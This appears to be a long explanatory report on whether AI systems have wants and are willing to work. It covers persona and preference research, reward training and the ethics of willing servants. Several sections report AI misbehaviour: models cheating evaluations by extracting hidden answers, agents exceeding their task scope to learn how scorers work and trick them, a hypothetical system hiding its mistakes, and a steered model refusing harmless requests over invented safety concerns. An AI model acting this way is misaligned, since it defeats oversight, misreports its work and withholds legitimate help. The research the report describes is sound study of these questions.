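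One commenter compared many human desires to an apple-pie business that forms when pies are profitable and dissolves without resistance when they aren't. Someone replied that the owner still wants money or standing after the business closes, so the temporary goal depended on lasting ones. That seems right about people, who want many things before they take up a project. But an AI system's only lasting want could be to follow whatever instructions it currently has. The system would then be like Parfit's friend, who wants to do whatever the other person wants.

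Soares could accept this, because he claims that a system must want something to do such a task, not that it must want any particular thing. He would agree that a system can replace the accounting software without wanting money, survival or even better accounts.

Some people reject the word "want" for machines altogether. The Computational Complexity blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) argues that a computer only follows instructions, so its goal-oriented behaviour comes from its training and is not evidence of independent agency. A commenter on the post asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. Eric Drexler has also argued that AI systems want nothing, and the next section discusses his argument. However, a system can want something in the behavioural sense even if that want comes entirely from training.

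Once these meanings are separated, both sides can accept that a system that finishes a six-month project steers towards finishing it, without necessarily feeling anything. They still disagree about whether skill at long tasks tends to produce wants that persist when the instructions change. Soares thinks a system that is good enough at overcoming obstacles will probably have acquired goals that nobody intended. Christiano thinks lasting wants are more likely to come from reward. In his view, a system that scores well in training across a wide variety of situations probably wants reward itself or something that reliably accompanies it, and this could happen even if every task is short.

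### The model, the prompt and the whole system

Suppose the company's system is a language model running in a loop, with a prompt stating the objective, some tools and a file of notes. Because its weights stay fixed, the model retains only what the software includes in its input text from one pass to the next. The project therefore stays on course mainly because of the notes and the stated objective.

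The company could find out where the target is by changing one part at a time:

- It could replace the objective with an instruction to keep the old software running. If the system starts doing that the next morning, the target was in the prompt.
- It could keep the objective and notes but swap in an equally capable model from another developer. If the project carries on as before, the target didn't depend on the original model's weights.
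- It could give the original model an unrelated job with no mention of accounting. If the model uses that job to advance the accounting project, the target is in its weights.

Someone who looks only at the model may say that it wants nothing beyond a good next step, while someone who looks at the whole system sees it overcome obstacles for six months. Both can be right, just as a calculator is still a tool when it is part of a larger machine that pursues a goal. One of Soares's critics made a similar point about corporations, which can carry out ten-year strategies with employees who think mostly about this week. The reply was that employees do want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs.

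The model has to contribute something like an employee's motivation, because the prompt couldn't steer the system if the model hadn't acquired a habit of doing what people ask in post-training.

The model also writes the notes. If the objective is to get every balance right and the model records it as "make the tests pass", later passes may work towards passing the tests instead. The system would then have a target that no user chose and that isn't in the weights. Anyone who read the notes could correct it, and in 2023 it reassured some of Soares's critics that people could read an agent's goals and reasoning. One of them added that this might stop being true if reinforcement learning became the main source of agents' ability, and developers have since relied on it more.

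### How the predictions have fared

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. To estimate the horizon, researchers time experts on software tasks, test models on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the models' success rates.

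*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. A METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy".

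In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Drawing on an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Six months is about 26 working weeks, or between four and five more doublings, so if the trend continued, models would be able to finish six-month tasks about 17 months from now. But the update rests partly on estimates of how long people would take, and Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement.

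AI systems have therefore become much better at long tasks since Soares wrote. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth mainly to systems being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This fits Soares's argument, because a system that corrects its mistakes is returning to a target.

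However, the tasks are a weak test of the argument. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways METR said its original tasks differ from real work. A computer can score them automatically, they involve no other agents, and they rarely have penalties for mistakes or limits on resources. They contain few surprises like the bank's new format or the payroll expert's resignation. A task can take an expert a long time and still have few such obstacles.

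Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than on benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, the task lengths still don't show why models struggle with messy work. Soares could say that they still don't want things strongly enough, and his critics could say that they lack knowledge or judgement.

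A run of the game Minecraft comes closer to showing how a model responds to a serious setback. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour test by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier system, but then an explosion destroyed its best equipment and it did little except farm potatoes for several hours. Vals AI wrote that the model "appeared defeated". Its behaviour was no longer directed at the larger goal, as Soares would expect of a system whose wanting is still weak. But this is only one run, and growing food is a defensible way to recover from such a loss.

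One of the 2023 commenters predicted that programmers would combine a model that wanted nothing with software that stored its goals and kept directing it back to them, which is roughly how today's agents work. Another gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI could write novels that blinded judges would rate at least as highly as a random novel from an American bookstore and, if so, an 85% chance that a system could do it while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. It's unclear whether anyone has run this comparison, and someone pointed out at the time that nobody had said how to measure whether a system is tool-like.

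Christiano asked for an example of a task that AI systems could not do until they wanted things. A defender of Soares's argument offered a test that Soares had proposed in another discussion, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990 and see whether it could reinvent certain later ideas about what superintelligent machines should do. That would test originality more than persistence. Without an agreed test, Soares's argument is weaker, because its defenders can explain almost any failure at a long task afterward as a lack of wanting.

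### Wants that might last beyond a task

Some recent models pursue a target that their users didn't choose. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's measured task-length horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts, so it partly reflects a decision about what counts as doing the task.

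In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) summarises an August report in which METR and Redwood Research inferred that OpenAI agents that exceeded their task in July most often did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. This is close to what Christiano predicted, since the agents were pursuing something correlated with reward. It also fits Soares's claim that a system's target may differ from the one its developers intended. It gives less support to his claim that wanting comes from the length of tasks, because an agent can also try to trick a scorer on a short task.

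An agent's desire for a high score on one task may end with that task, and the agent may then pursue the score on the next. But if a model tends to pursue the score in every task, that tendency is a lasting property of its weights, and a user can't remove it just by assigning different work. The prompt may still strengthen or weaken it, and METR believes the wording of the prompts in its own software can affect how often models cheat. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out what motives lie behind such incidents and how training and the conditions of use produced them.

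Researchers could show the kind of want that most worries Soares only by finding a model that pursues the same outcome through unrelated tasks, including tasks whose instructions oppose it. More capable models also don't always go beyond their tasks more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, built after the July incident, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI ran its own test on its own models, and a different test might rank the two differently. But if the result holds up, developers can make a model better at long tasks and less inclined to go beyond them.

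## How training makes a language model ready to work, and whether that is willingness

Even a model that never goes beyond its task must be disposed to do it. A person who takes a bookkeeping job already has that disposition from upbringing, habit and the need for money, while a language model acquires it piece by piece in training.

### What each stage contributes

Learning to predict text teaches a model how people write when they are working, but also when they are bored, resentful or putting something off. This training alone doesn't make it carry out tasks. Given a forum post that begins, "Month-end again, and I've been staring at these invoices since nine," a model with only this training would probably continue with a complaint, because such posts usually do. It might follow a bare request to reconcile a ledger with another request, since lists of requests are common too.

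In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) calls this route the "mimicry channel". The people in the training text want to go on living, seek power and make long plans, and the right context can bring out the same patterns in a model. Reluctance to work can arise in the same way.

Instruction training makes continuations in which the assistant does the job much more likely than others, because developers have little reason to include an assistant that delays among their examples of good answers. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) add in *The Assistant Axis* that developers may also shape the assistant with human ratings of its answers or a written specification of how it should behave. After this training, the model will usually start a job when someone asks.

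Reinforcement learning on tasks makes a model more persistent. A model that only imitates good answers may stop at the first error message. When a grader scores finished work, attempts that recover from the error get higher scores than attempts that stop there, so the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the recovery, such as rereading the bank statement or trying another method. The algorithm also strengthens shortcuts that fool the grader, which may be how GPT-5.6 Sol came to cheat in METR's tests.

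Developers also train the model to refuse some requests. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) ranked thousands of tasks by how readily Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, chose them. Requests for help with bribing employees to leak information and with faking videos of satisfied customers came near the bottom. If a model posts a real invoice and refuses to forge one, training probably explains both, so the refusal may be no better evidence of a will of its own than the obedience.

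### Why a reward is not a wage

People sometimes imagine that a model works for its reward as an accountant works for her salary. The arithmetic of training doesn't fit this comparison. Take a very simple model that either finishes a ledger or gives up, and let a single weight, *w*, fix its chance of finishing at *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). In a standard method called policy gradient, the average change in *w* after one attempt is a step size multiplied by

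*p*(1 − *p*) × (reward for finishing − reward for giving up).

Suppose *p* starts at 50%, the step size is 1, and the rewards are 1 for finishing and 0 for giving up. The average change is then 0.25, which would raise *p* to about 56%. If the rewards were 101 and 100 instead, it would still be 0.25. An accountant offered £101 to finish or £100 to give up would probably give up, but the model's average rate of learning to finish is unchanged, because the algorithm responds only to the difference between the rewards.

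The model doesn't usually see the score and can't save or spend it. As *p* approaches 100%, the formula approaches zero, so training has almost no further effect, but the habit of finishing tasks remains. The model also keeps this habit after developers release it and stop scoring it, whereas an accountant would soon stop working without a salary.

Drexler writes in a footnote that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play. In the ledger example, every attempt begins with a ledger in front of the model, so the algorithm compares finishing with giving up and never tests whether having a ledger is better than having none. A model could therefore become excellent at ledgers without any tendency to look for them. To train that tendency, developers would have to start some attempts without a ledger and reward the model for finding one.

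Training can still produce a goal, but the reward alone doesn't determine which. Three models might score equally well on the ledgers:

- one that has a habit of doing what worked before
- one that steers towards correct accounts
- one that steers towards passing the check

As long as only correct accounts pass the check, the training algorithm can't distinguish between a model that steers towards correct accounts, one that steers towards passing, and one that acts from habit. Suppose the checker looks only at totals, and a payment has gone to the wrong supplier's account, so the totals still agree. The first model would move the payment, although this wouldn't raise its score. The second would leave it, and the third would do whatever had usually worked in similar cases. The OpenAI agents that tried in July to find out how their scorer worked look more like the second model. That is a finding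 about those agents and doesn't follow from the use of reward.

### The character that does the work

Post-training builds the helpful assistant from what is already in the model. Lu and colleagues looked for its origins in three open models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost. Each role had five prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each one. The researchers then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways the averages differed.

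In all three models, the characters differed most along a range from fantastical ones, such as bards and ghosts, to ones like evaluators and consultants. The models' usual assistant persona was close to the consultants' end. The researchers then defined an "Assistant Axis" as the difference between the average activations for the assistant and for the other roles.

Lu and colleagues tested how much of this existed before post-training by taking two models that had only learned to predict text and pushing their activations towards the assistant end. Such models don't hold conversations, so they were given sentences to complete, such as "My job is to". With the push, the completions described helpful professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often, and religious or spiritual callings less often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant is based mainly on helpful human characters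 the model had already learned, and picks up other associations, such as being an AI, later. The training text includes both grumbling and conscientious accountants, and post-training makes the conscientious one the default.

The default assistant persona is not very stable. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to it when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message was a good predictor of how close a model was to the persona, but a poor predictor of how far it had moved since its previous answer. Bounded tasks and technical questions kept the models in the persona, so steady work such as bookkeeping should help to maintain it.

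Prompts that deliberately assigned a harmful character had a much larger effect. With these prompts, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5% when they received the questions alone. In two of the models, Lu and colleagues cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% by limiting how far the activations could move from the assistant end, with no loss on their tests of ability. Developers can therefore keep a model in its assistant character to some extent, but training alone hadn't done so.

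### Whether anything beneath the character has preferences

If a prompt can change the character, it might also change which tasks the model prefers. Alternatively, one agent with its own lasting preferences might play all the characters. Some researchers picture this agent as a "Shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing the characters as masks. In that case, an assistant that does the accounts cheerfully might be a character played by an agent that would prefer not to do them.

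Gilg and colleagues looked for evidence inside Gemma-3-27B and a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. They offered each model pairs of tasks, let it choose which task in each pair to complete, and used the choices to calculate a utility for each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates a task's utility from the model's activations. On tasks left out of the probe's training, its estimates correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

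The probe seems to detect more than the subject of a task. When a prompt told the model that it adored cheese, its scores for tasks involving cheese rose, and so did the model's tendency to choose those tasks. The researchers could also control Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other, a technique called steering. The chance that Gemma chose a given task was about 1% or about 99%, depending on which way they steered. Steering in a random direction had no effect.

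They then gave Gemma six other personas, including a mathematician, an evil persona, and a slacker whose prompt read "Effort is your enemy". The slacker's favourite tasks included a true-or-false question about whether sharks are mammals. The assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with a weak positive correlation of 0.24, even though the two personas' utilities had a slightly negative correlation of −0.15. This suggests that the probe had learned more than the assistant's own preferences. In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict. Steering with the assistant's probe also worked on all six other personas.

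In Gemma, the personas seem to share part of the mechanism for ranking tasks, even though their rankings differ. This doesn't show that a single agent underlies them. If the assistant's preferences lay beneath every persona, the probes' predictions should have leaned towards those preferences. Instead, each probe's predictions leaned more towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Once the researchers allowed for this, the predictions resembled the assistant's preferences no more than the mathematician's. The test could still have missed a hidden agent whose preferences resembled none of the seven personas'.

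Even the shared machinery may not be general. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's weights, the assistant's probe barely predicted the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10), and the sadist's probe barely predicted the assistant's (0.05). Steering also didn't control Qwen's choices as it had Gemma's. On a small Llama model, however, the assistant's probe did work on 11 characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may compress its preferences into a shared form, while a larger one keeps them separate.

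On this evidence, it makes more sense to ask whether a particular persona is willing to do the accounts than whether the model is. The same weights can produce a persona that is keen on accounting or one that avoids work, and nobody has found an underlying reluctance to work that both share. But this experiment only offered choices between two tasks, so a persona that prefers ledgers to poems might still prefer to stop working. A later section covers which tasks models choose.

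At one extreme of steering in open-ended conversation, Gemma rated its willingness to do a task at 0 out of 10 and refused harmless requests, citing invented safety concerns. At the other extreme, it rated its willingness at 12 out of 10 but still refused some work as beneath it, so the steering direction doesn't simply represent obedience.

### Breeding for usefulness

Drexler argues that people expect the wrong motives from AI because every intelligent creature they know of evolved. Evolution selects whole organisms, and only those that survive long enough to reproduce leave descendants, so self-preservation came before everything else. Developers select weights, designs and training methods by how well the resulting system does its tasks, regardless of whether any individual system persists. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals and expects it to produce "responsive agency",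 a disposition to apply intelligence to a task when someone assigns one.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry reaches a similar conclusion in *What Does AI Want?* He thinks we use the word "goal" both for the drives of an evolved creature, which it can't negotiate away, which hold in every situation and which serve a self it tries to preserve, and for the narrow, context-dependent targets of a digital system. He applies the same distinction to deception. A moth whose wings mislead predators leaves more descendants, so the deception serves its genes. But when a language model misleads a user, he writes, its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the user believes it.

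This last claim is hasty. Drexler himself describes systems in which many deployed copies share updates based on their combined experience. If users give high ratings to pleasing but misleading answers, the next update may make such answers more common across the copies, even if the model has no stake in this.

The argument about selection gives a good reason not to expect intelligence alone to make a machine fear death or resent long hours. It doesn't establish the claim in Drexler's title that AI systems want nothing. Breeding for usefulness gave dogs wants that were useful to people, and some of these wants persist when they are no longer useful. Bales (2024) remarks in *Against Willing Servitude* that a labrador often wants to fetch more than anyone wants it to. A model selected for finishing tasks could likewise keep working on a set of accounts after the client had lost interest.

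Boudry writes that an AI system will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks it anything. This is true of a model without software to prompt it, but it describes when the model runs, not how it behaves while running. A person under anaesthetic also does nothing, but she still wants to see her children, so inactivity doesn't show a lack of wants.

Drexler accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of people, design choices and commercial pressure can all produce goal-directed behaviour, including self-preservation. He calls this "contingent agency", because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. The July incident at OpenAI fits this description fairly well, since the agents were apparently trying to trick a scorer, not to survive. One reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents now pursue goals for much longer than they did a year ago, and that agents with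 stable long-term goals will probably follow. If so, it would matter little to anyone affected that developers could have chosen differently.

### Competition as a source of selfishness

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will act on AI systems. Natural selection requires only a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. Competing companies would create these conditions by copying the systems that do well and dropping the rest. Hendrycks expects traits that help a system spread to become common, including selfish ones that nobody asked for.

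Two hypothetical bookkeeping systems each start with 1,000 clients. The first flags its own mistakes and keeps records in a format that any competing system can read. The second hides its mistakes and keeps records that only it can use. If the first loses 20% of its clients each year and the second loses 5%, they have about 328 and 774 clients after five years. Both have shrunk, but the second system's share of their combined clients has risen from 50% to about 70%. This shift harms clients, and it happens without any program copying itself or trying to survive.

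Boudry had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*, written with Simon Friederich. They argue that the selection of AI systems involves intelligent planning, so even a ruthless market may not favour selfish traits. Wild animals have no buyers, but in the example clients could insist on a standard format, auditors could look for buried mistakes, and the developer could retrain the system.

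How well this answers Hendrycks depends on how much the planners can see. Three critics of Boudry point out in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Breeders could at least see which dogs bit people, though, while a mistake buried in a ledger is hard to select against because nobody sees it.

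Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion in one case. If superintelligent systems "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing like wild organisms, they could seriously endanger human societies. Boudry therefore supports a ban on releasing AI agents that can copy themselves.

The two sides differ less about work than it seems. A self-serving accounting system would still do accounts, because that is what gets it copied. The difference would show when the work threatened the system's own position. If a client asked it to move all the records to a competitor's product, a system selected only for usefulness should do so as carefully as any other job.

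### Servants who want to serve

Suppose developers built a machine that wanted only to serve. By this report's definition, it would be willing if it could really decline the work but did it anyway. In people, willingness also matters morally. If an accountant could easily leave her job but stays, that is some evidence that the job doesn't wrong her. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine's willingness would be similar evidence if its makers gave it the desire to serve.

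The question is important only if the machine has moral status, meaning it matters for its own sake, as people and many animals do. The philosophers below assume it does. Bales describes the most favourable case he can. His servants are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, never have to do anything immoral and could leave at any time. They have wanted to serve since they first existed, so nobody has overwritten an earlier desire.

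Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends creating machines like these as unpaid workers. Critics object that his argument would also permit engineering humans who were eager to serve. Petersen answers that few ethical views can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the few available explanations don't apply to robots. One such explanation might be that a life of service would frustrate the ordinary human longings an engineered human would still have, which a robot need not have.

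It is also unclear whom developers would wrong by building a willing servant. If they decided against it, they would build either nothing or a machine with such different desires that it would be somebody else. So the servant can't complain that it could have had a freer life, and a happy life of service may be no worse for it than no life at all.

Bales thinks this puzzle depends on a false principle, that an act can be wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. Suppose a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is in the toilet because he thinks she should eat something healthier. She may end up no worse off, but he has still overridden her decision. Bales also uses a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Most people would condemn them even if the child's life turned out to be worth living.

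The philosopher Bartek Chomanski thinks that anyone who builds artificial servants with human-level intelligence shows a vice, manipulativeness. He grants that such servants might benefit society overall, and that on some accounts they would be fully autonomous. But he compares their makers to someone who uses highly effective subliminal messages to steer other people's choices. He thinks that building machines with an 80% chance of choosing service over another life would still be manipulative, though he admits that any exact threshold may be arbitrary.

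Bales's objection concerns the servant's autonomy, its ability to govern itself. The servant's desires are derivative, since it wants to vacuum only because a person wants a clean room. Bales compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. The wife still has some wishes of her own, but the servant has none. Bales thinks that a life aimed so completely at someone else's wishes shows a lack of self-respect, and that the servant's makers fail to respect its agency by creating such a life.

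### Desires that nobody chose

People don't choose their first desires either, and all three positions have to account for that. A baby doesn't decide to want milk or company. An accountant's love of order may come from her genes and a tidy father, but nobody concludes from this that she is unwilling to do the accounts.

This fact supports Petersen's position. If a person can be willing because of a desire they didn't choose, then a machine isn't unwilling just because it didn't choose its desire to serve. But the argument doesn't show that every way of acquiring a desire is equally acceptable. Bales borrows an example from Alfred Mele about two graduate students. Ann became industrious on her own, while Beth was easy-going until a dean hypnotised her into being like Ann. Both now want to work all weekend, but most people would think something has gone wrong only in Beth's case.

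Chomanski's charge of manipulation still stands after the comparison with evolution and parenting. Evolution has no intentions, so it can't manipulate anyone. Parents do have intentions, and people criticise those who raise a child to care only about pleasing them. However, the charge is about the makers. If an identical machine came into existence by accident, nobody would have manipulated it, yet it would be just as willing. So even if the charge is a reason not to build willing servants, it doesn't cast doubt on their willingness.

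Bales agrees that people may be born with desires they can't shed, such as the desires for food and warmth, but these belong to a mental life that also contains many desires they can shed and many that developed later. The servant in his argument has nothing else by which to judge its desire to serve, so it could never give that desire up. He doesn't object to breeding labradors, Petersen's example, because a labrador wants many things besides fetching and has a simpler kind of agency to respect.

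This reply seems right about Bales's servant, but it limits his conclusion. A couple might have a child partly because they need help on the farm. The child may grow up liking farm work, but she also has friends and opinions, and could choose other work. Bales allows that a machine with a wider range of desires, many of which it could give up, might serve people to some extent without losing its autonomy. A machine's willingness would be doubtful if it cared about nothing else. His argument also depends on disputed theories that autonomy involves a person's relationships and history, and he admits that autonomy might require something different in machines than in people.

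Language models don't fit the imagined servant well. They first learn from the writing of people who wanted many things, and developers then train them to be helpful. Bales notes that changing a system's desires during training might amount to brainwashing, but sets that problem aside. If a model that had only learned to predict text already had settled desires, post-training would resemble what the dean did to Beth. The work on personas makes that comparison doubtful for the first round of post-training, because a model at that stage can write as almost any character and has no settled character to override. Retraining an established assistant that already had stable preferences would be closer to Beth's case.

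Gilg and colleagues used steering, which adjusts a model's activations, to raise Gemma's rated willingness to do a task from 0 to 12 out of 10 without giving it any new reason to do the task. If a system with moral status accepted a job while steered this way, its acceptance would mainly be evidence of what somebody had done to its activations.

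## Effort, boredom and laziness

When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma to the extreme of willingness, it still refused some work as beneath it. Many people would expect the same of a much more capable machine. In 2013, a commenter on *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, a post about whether automation causes lasting unemployment, doubted that a superintelligent being would want to do any human job, least of all a menial one. The commenter thought it would surely rather spend its time on whatever complex things interested it.

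Someone replied to the commenter that a superintelligence might enjoy a banal job most, because nothing is boring in itself. The commenter thought this very unlikely, arguing that a machine would need goals that made it learn as much as possible to become superintelligent, so it wouldn't sit through work that was 99% repetitive. It would set up a trigger to alert it to the interesting 1%. The response was that a machine can value learning purely as a means. A machine that wants only paperclips has good reason to study how to make them, and it won't get bored with making them once it has perfected the method.

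Using the trigger is also a way of doing the job, just as an accountant who writes a script to match routine payments and reviews only the exceptions still closes the books.

### Why thinking feels like work

The objection is persuasive because people find repetitive or demanding work unpleasant. Psychologists study this with tasks such as the N-back, in which a person watches a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, report that people usually choose an easier version over a harder one, and that they give up money and even accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured the cost by how much less money people would accept to do an easier version. If someone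 is equally happy with £1.50 for an easy version and £2 for a hard one, the extra effort costs them 50p.

One explanation for why thinking feels effortful is that it uses up a physical resource. In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) proposed instead that effort is the feeling of weighing a task's benefits against its opportunity cost, which is the value of the next-best thing a person could be doing. This cost arises because the mental processes that people use for demanding tasks can serve only a few tasks at once. While an accountant is using them on invoices, she can't use them to plan a holiday. On this theory, the feeling of effort pushes her to put less into the invoices.

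Otto and colleagues point out that the opportunity cost theory does not easily explain why a 3-back task feels harder than a 2-back, since the next-best activity, such as daydreaming, is worth the same in both cases. The theory can explain the difference if the 2-back leaves more room for daydreaming, but this depends on how one defines opportunity cost. They also review rival theories, on which effort reflects how far people have to revise their beliefs, or the energy needed to hold the brain in states that are hard to reach.

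In *When do we experience effort?*, Holton and Holton (2026) reject cost theories altogether. They imagine someone cycling up a steep hill to a party. If she hears that Beyoncé has turned up, the ride becomes far more worthwhile, but it still feels like hard work. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks a teacher's rebuke, which is a cost, but watching television rarely feels effortful. They conclude that people feel effort when they resist a signal such as fatigue, pain, frustration or boredom.

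Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, argue that boredom is useful because it moves people on to new goals when their current one no longer benefits them. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite, because boredom pushes people away from surroundings that offer little information and curiosity pulls them towards a particular source of it.

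People don't always avoid effort, though. Dreisbach and Jurczyk (2021) note in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* that some people climb mountains or play chess in their spare time when they could take the cable car or watch television.

### What copying changes

An accountant has one free hour. She could reconcile a ledger, which is worth £40 to her firm, or solve a tax problem worth £60. If she does the ledger, the firm goes without the £60. A software system could run as two copies and do both jobs at once. If an hour of computing costs £2 per copy, the firm gains £96. The 2013 objection assumes that a superintelligence would have only one mind's worth of time.

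Copying doesn't eliminate opportunity costs, because chips and electricity are limited. If the firm could afford to run only one copy, it should have that copy solve the tax problem. But the firm can make this decision by comparing prices, so the copy doesn't need to find ledgers unpleasant.

Tiredness would also be less useful to a language model, because it processes the thousandth invoice with the same weights as the first. If the Holtons are right, a machine would feel effort only if it had something like fatigue or boredom to resist, and its ability to finish a long job would not be evidence that it had either.

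Even a system that can be copied needs to notice when an approach has stopped working. A bored accountant would give up on a broken bank connection after a few attempts. A system with no equivalent of boredom might try 10,000 times, and running more copies would multiply the waste. A milder version of this problem appeared in the bookkeeping models that kept exploring past their best answer after Benchek and colleagues lifted the token limit.

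### Curiosity and boredom without the feelings

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could do this useful work by calculating the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do if it finds something out before acting. For example, a system could decide which payments to check without any interest in suppliers. Suppose each check costs £5 in computing time. If a payment to an unfamiliar supplier has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost £1,000, checking it saves £20 on average, so it is worth doing. If the monthly rent has a 0.1% chance of containing the same error, checking it saves only £1 on average, so the system should skip it.

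Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine wouldn't need real curiosity to make discoveries whose value nobody can estimate in advance. A person might poke at an odd patch of earth for no particular reason and find buried treasure, but evolution shaped human hunches about what is worth poking at by keeping the ones that worked. A machine could work out a similar policy from past cases. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but investigate discoloured earth only when doing so took little effort.

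Boredom has a counterpart in decision theory, the exploration–exploitation trade-off. A program that has 1,000 invoices to match and four ways of matching them might try each method on 20 invoices, then use the best one for the other 920. It would not switch methods just for a change. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then make the best one over and over until the end of time, knowing that a person would find this boring but not caring.

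The cheesecake plan works only if the best recipe stays the best. A program that processes invoices and stopped exploring in January will do badly if suppliers change their format in March, so it should occasionally test alternatives. A bigger difficulty is that a machine can't calculate the value of every fact it might look up. It needs shortcuts, and one of them, "look into whatever is surprising", resembles curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares think pure calculation is the most likely method for a superintelligence, but they allow that language models may come to value some kinds of exploration for their own sake.

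They don't think a machine without human curiosity would adopt it just because people enjoy it. They compare this to taking a drug that would delight someone every time she opened a car door. The drug wouldn't make her any better at buying groceries, and it might make her worse if she stood there opening and closing the door.

Engineers can also build in curiosity deliberately. Jürgen Schmidhuber developed an early form of artificial curiosity in the early 1990s, and researchers have since tried many ways of adding an exploration bonus to the reward in reinforcement learning. A simple bonus is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the system has met a situation. If posting an invoice earns 0.2, the first invoice of a new type earns 1.2 including the bonus, and the hundredth earns 0.3. Exploration bonuses help when ordinary rewards are so rare that a system might never find one by chance.

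Unlike the value of information, the bonus doesn't depend on whether the discovery is useful. If engineers reward a system for seeing things it can't predict, it can keep collecting the bonus forever by watching a stream of random numbers. A system that calculated the value of information would ignore the stream unless the numbers could improve one of its decisions.

A system trained with such a bonus might develop a lasting preference for novelty. The 2013 commenter would then be right about that system, since it would leave the invoices for something new when it could. But the preference would come from its training, and a much less intelligent system could have it too. Any aversion to tedious tasks in language models, which a later section covers, may also come from training rather than intelligence.

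### Where a lazy agent stops

Unlike a bored agent, which wants to do something else, a lazy agent wants to do less. An agent is lazy here if it counts its own effort as bad in itself, apart from anything else the effort could have achieved. It wants the ledger finished but minds doing the work. An accountant who skips a ledger to work on a more valuable tax problem isn't lazy, and neither is the program from earlier that declined the accounts because it ranked finished accounts as bad.

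It chooses the amount of work that maximises

value of the result − *c* × effort,

where *c* is the cost it puts on each hour of effort. The table shows the totals for a set of accounts that becomes more valuable with each hour of work, but by less each time.

| Hours worked | Value of the accounts | Total if *c* = 2 | Total if *c* = 10 | Total if *c* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
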